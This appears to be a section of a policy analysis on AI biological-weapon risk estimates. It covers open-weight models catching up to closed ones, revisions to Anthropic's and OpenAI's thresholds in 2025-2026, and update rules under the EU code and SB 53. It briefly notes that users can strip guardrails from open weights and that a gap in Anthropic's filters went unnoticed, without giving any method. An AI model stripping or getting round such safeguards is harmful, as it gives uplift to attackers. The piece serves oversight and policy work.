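### When an open-weight model catches up

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Users can remove its guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), and the developer can't recall the copies.

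Suppose only one company in the invented country has a model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Its safeguards block three-quarters of the uplift, so the model adds 500 expected deaths a year instead of 2,000. Another company then releases an equally capable open-weight model.

| Expected deaths a year | Before the release | After, if all attackers can use the open model | After, if 80% can |
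|---|---|---|---|
| Added by all AI | 500 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| First company's marginal risk | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Prevented by its safeguards | 1,500 | 0 | 300 |

The first company's marginal risk falls by at least four-fifths, while the total risk from AI more than triples. The company's old estimate is now wrong about both, even though the company has done nothing differently.

Anthropic's measure of absolute risk would not capture this increase, because it assumes that other developers follow the same practices as the company whose risk is being measured. In the example, that figure stays at 500, because there would be no unprotected model if everyone had the first company's safeguards. A report with only Anthropic's two measures would therefore show one figure falling and the other unchanged while the danger to the public quadrupled. Developers should add a third figure, the total risk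 given the models that others have actually released.

Whether the first company's safeguards are still worth having depends on how many attackers can use the open model. If 20% can't, perhaps because they lack the hardware or the knowledge to run it, the safeguards still prevent 300 deaths a year.

Measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cautions that this figure uses a generous definition of catching up. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks for models available by June 2026, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests.

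*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

None of these measurements is specific to biology. If biology follows the same pattern, with a lag of 4 to 10 months, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) between September 2025 and March 2026. One would match Claude Mythos 5 (released in June 2026) between October 2026 and April 2027. AISI's results make the early end of that range more plausible. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026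 and protects as a possible CB-1 model.

Safeguards on closed models may keep an ability from most attackers for less than a year, unless developers of open-weight models also withhold it. An estimate that relies on safeguards should state when its author expects an equivalent model without safeguards to become available.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

Developers have mostly revised their verdicts when releasing a new model. But some of the most important revisions changed the assumed attacker or corrected a mistake about safeguards.

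| Date | Revision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 stronger protections | Model and evidence |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its thresholds | Assumed actor |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites CB-2 | Assumed actor and the help that counts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2 | Model and evidence |
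| August 2026 | Anthropic raises its risk rating for February | Evidence about safeguards |
| September 2026 | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1 | Model |

Both decisions in 2025 were precautions, and neither company changed its assumptions about the attacker. Opus 4 had stayed below Anthropic's threshold in the planning trial, but the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

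Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy had little to do with new evidence about biology. The original policy consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain ability. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

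The assumed attacker also changed. According to the change log on Anthropic's policy page (2026), a threshold added in March 2025 concerned state programmes with moderate resources. The February 2026 version covered any threat actor with moderate resources, such as a team backed by experts. This brought in non-state groups, but only for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

In May, Anthropic began counting only help that replaces scarce experts, as the previous section described. But it also lowered the threshold for harm, and the July text covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. The July footnotes also describe the attacker more precisely than before. One example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI help, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.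 This attacker resembles Righetti's "somewhat capable group".

The footnotes also suggest comparing the team's chance of success with what it would be if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A fixed baseline makes the threshold more stable, because a rival developer's new model can't make the assessed model's help look smaller.

Two weeks after the May revision, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards would give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2. The timing makes it hard to tell how much of that conclusion came from the new wording rather than the model. In an earlier case, eight days before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its stronger security standard had to stop.

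Anthropic had said in April that it would probably change the wording, and its stated aim was to track the danger better, so the timing doesn't prove that it moved the threshold to fit the model. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that the bar for changing rules should be much higher, especially when a company is responding to a pending event. A developer could address this objection by publishing its verdict under both wordings for the first model it assesses after a change. Anthropic partly did this in its August report. According to The Next Web, the company acknowledged that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

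The August correction shows how an estimate can be wrong from the start. The gap in Anthropic's filters was already open when the company published its February rating, and its report did not cover the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist. That is the right kind of inference, because such a mistake should widen an estimate's range as well as move its centre.

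A developer can also give successive models the same classification while the risk grows. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July and Opus 5.5 as CB-1 in September, but the only upper limit on CB-1 is the CB-2 threshold. Suppose one CB-1 model raises an attacker's chance of success in the invented country from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, and a later CB-1 model raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The older model would add 500 expected deaths a year, and the newer one would add 4,000.

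Existing tests may not reveal such growth. For known weapons, Anthropic reserves its expensive trials with people for models below the frontier, whose required safeguards could depend on the results. It didn't repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. Knowledge tests are cheap to repeat but are becoming less able to measure further improvement. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat all of SecureBio's human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge.

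The newest statement comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing as saying that the company's most capable models have demonstrated abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors". This is blunter than the February report, which described the company's uncertainty as high. However, companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such filings, so the sentence is weak evidence that Anthropic has raised its estimate.

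### What companies and laws require

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic now expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its May 2026 revision also refined the rules for updates on individual models between reports.

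OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights, makes the previous assessment inapplicable. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the example where 80% of attackers can use the open model, dropping the safeguards would add 300 expected deaths a year, so the decision would depend on whether OpenAI considers that increase meaningful.

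The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

| | Fixed interval | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Updates on individual models |
| EU code of practice | Review of the safety framework every 12 months; updated reports on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
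| SB 53 | Review of the safety framework every year; summaries of risk from internal use every 3 months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model; a critical safety incident |

The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to state their assumptions. A model report must explain why the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would fail. A developer that assumed attackers had no unprotected alternative should therefore list the release of a comparable open-weight model as one of those conditions.

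However, the code's six-month update requirement doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same, so there is no fixed date for an update when only the outside world has changed. The developer must still update its report if it has reason to think its argument has failed, but this depends on someone at the company noticing the failure.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their criteria for updating their safety frameworks, but not their estimates of how many people might attempt an attack. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

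SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to argue that its model adds no marginal risk merely because an open-weight model would give the same answer. Anthropic's own policy defines catastrophic risk differently, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents, so it has to keep two sets of assumptions up to date.

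### Fixed dates and event triggers

A fixed date forces a developer to look for gradual changes that no single event would reveal, such as a slow rise in the number of interested people, but the information can become outdated between reports. Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, covered events only up to 15 July. If the next one appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on seven-month-old information. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that an open-weight model could catch up in less than seven months.

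Event triggers are faster but depend on someone noticing the event. Anthropic's regular tests compared its filters across customer platforms, so they could not reveal the gap on the contractors' platforms. Some evidence is also slow to update. MCNAIR, the group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic depends on tests that people have to run, which a company can't repeat every time a rival releases a model.

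Combining scheduled reviews with event triggers works better than using either alone. If changes can happen at any time, an annual review finds them after six months on average, and a six-monthly review after three. Suppose event triggers catch 70% of changes within a month and the rest wait for the next review. The average delay is then at most 2.5 months with annual reviews and 1.6 months with six-monthly ones.

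The triggers should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether they have occurred. A developer could promise to revise its estimate within a month if an open-weight model matches the test scores at which the developer first applied stronger safeguards. It could also promise a revision within a month of the results of Active Site's planned follow-up laboratory trial, and decide beforehand how a higher or lower success rate would change its uplift figure. Even one confirmed serious attempt to start an epidemic should prompt a review of the intent rate.

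Outside bodies could watch for some of these events. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could run the same biology tests on every leading model, including open-weight ones, and publish the date when each passes a given score. But because the lab might test models from companies that fund it, the government should make sure that those companies can't choose the tests or delay the results.
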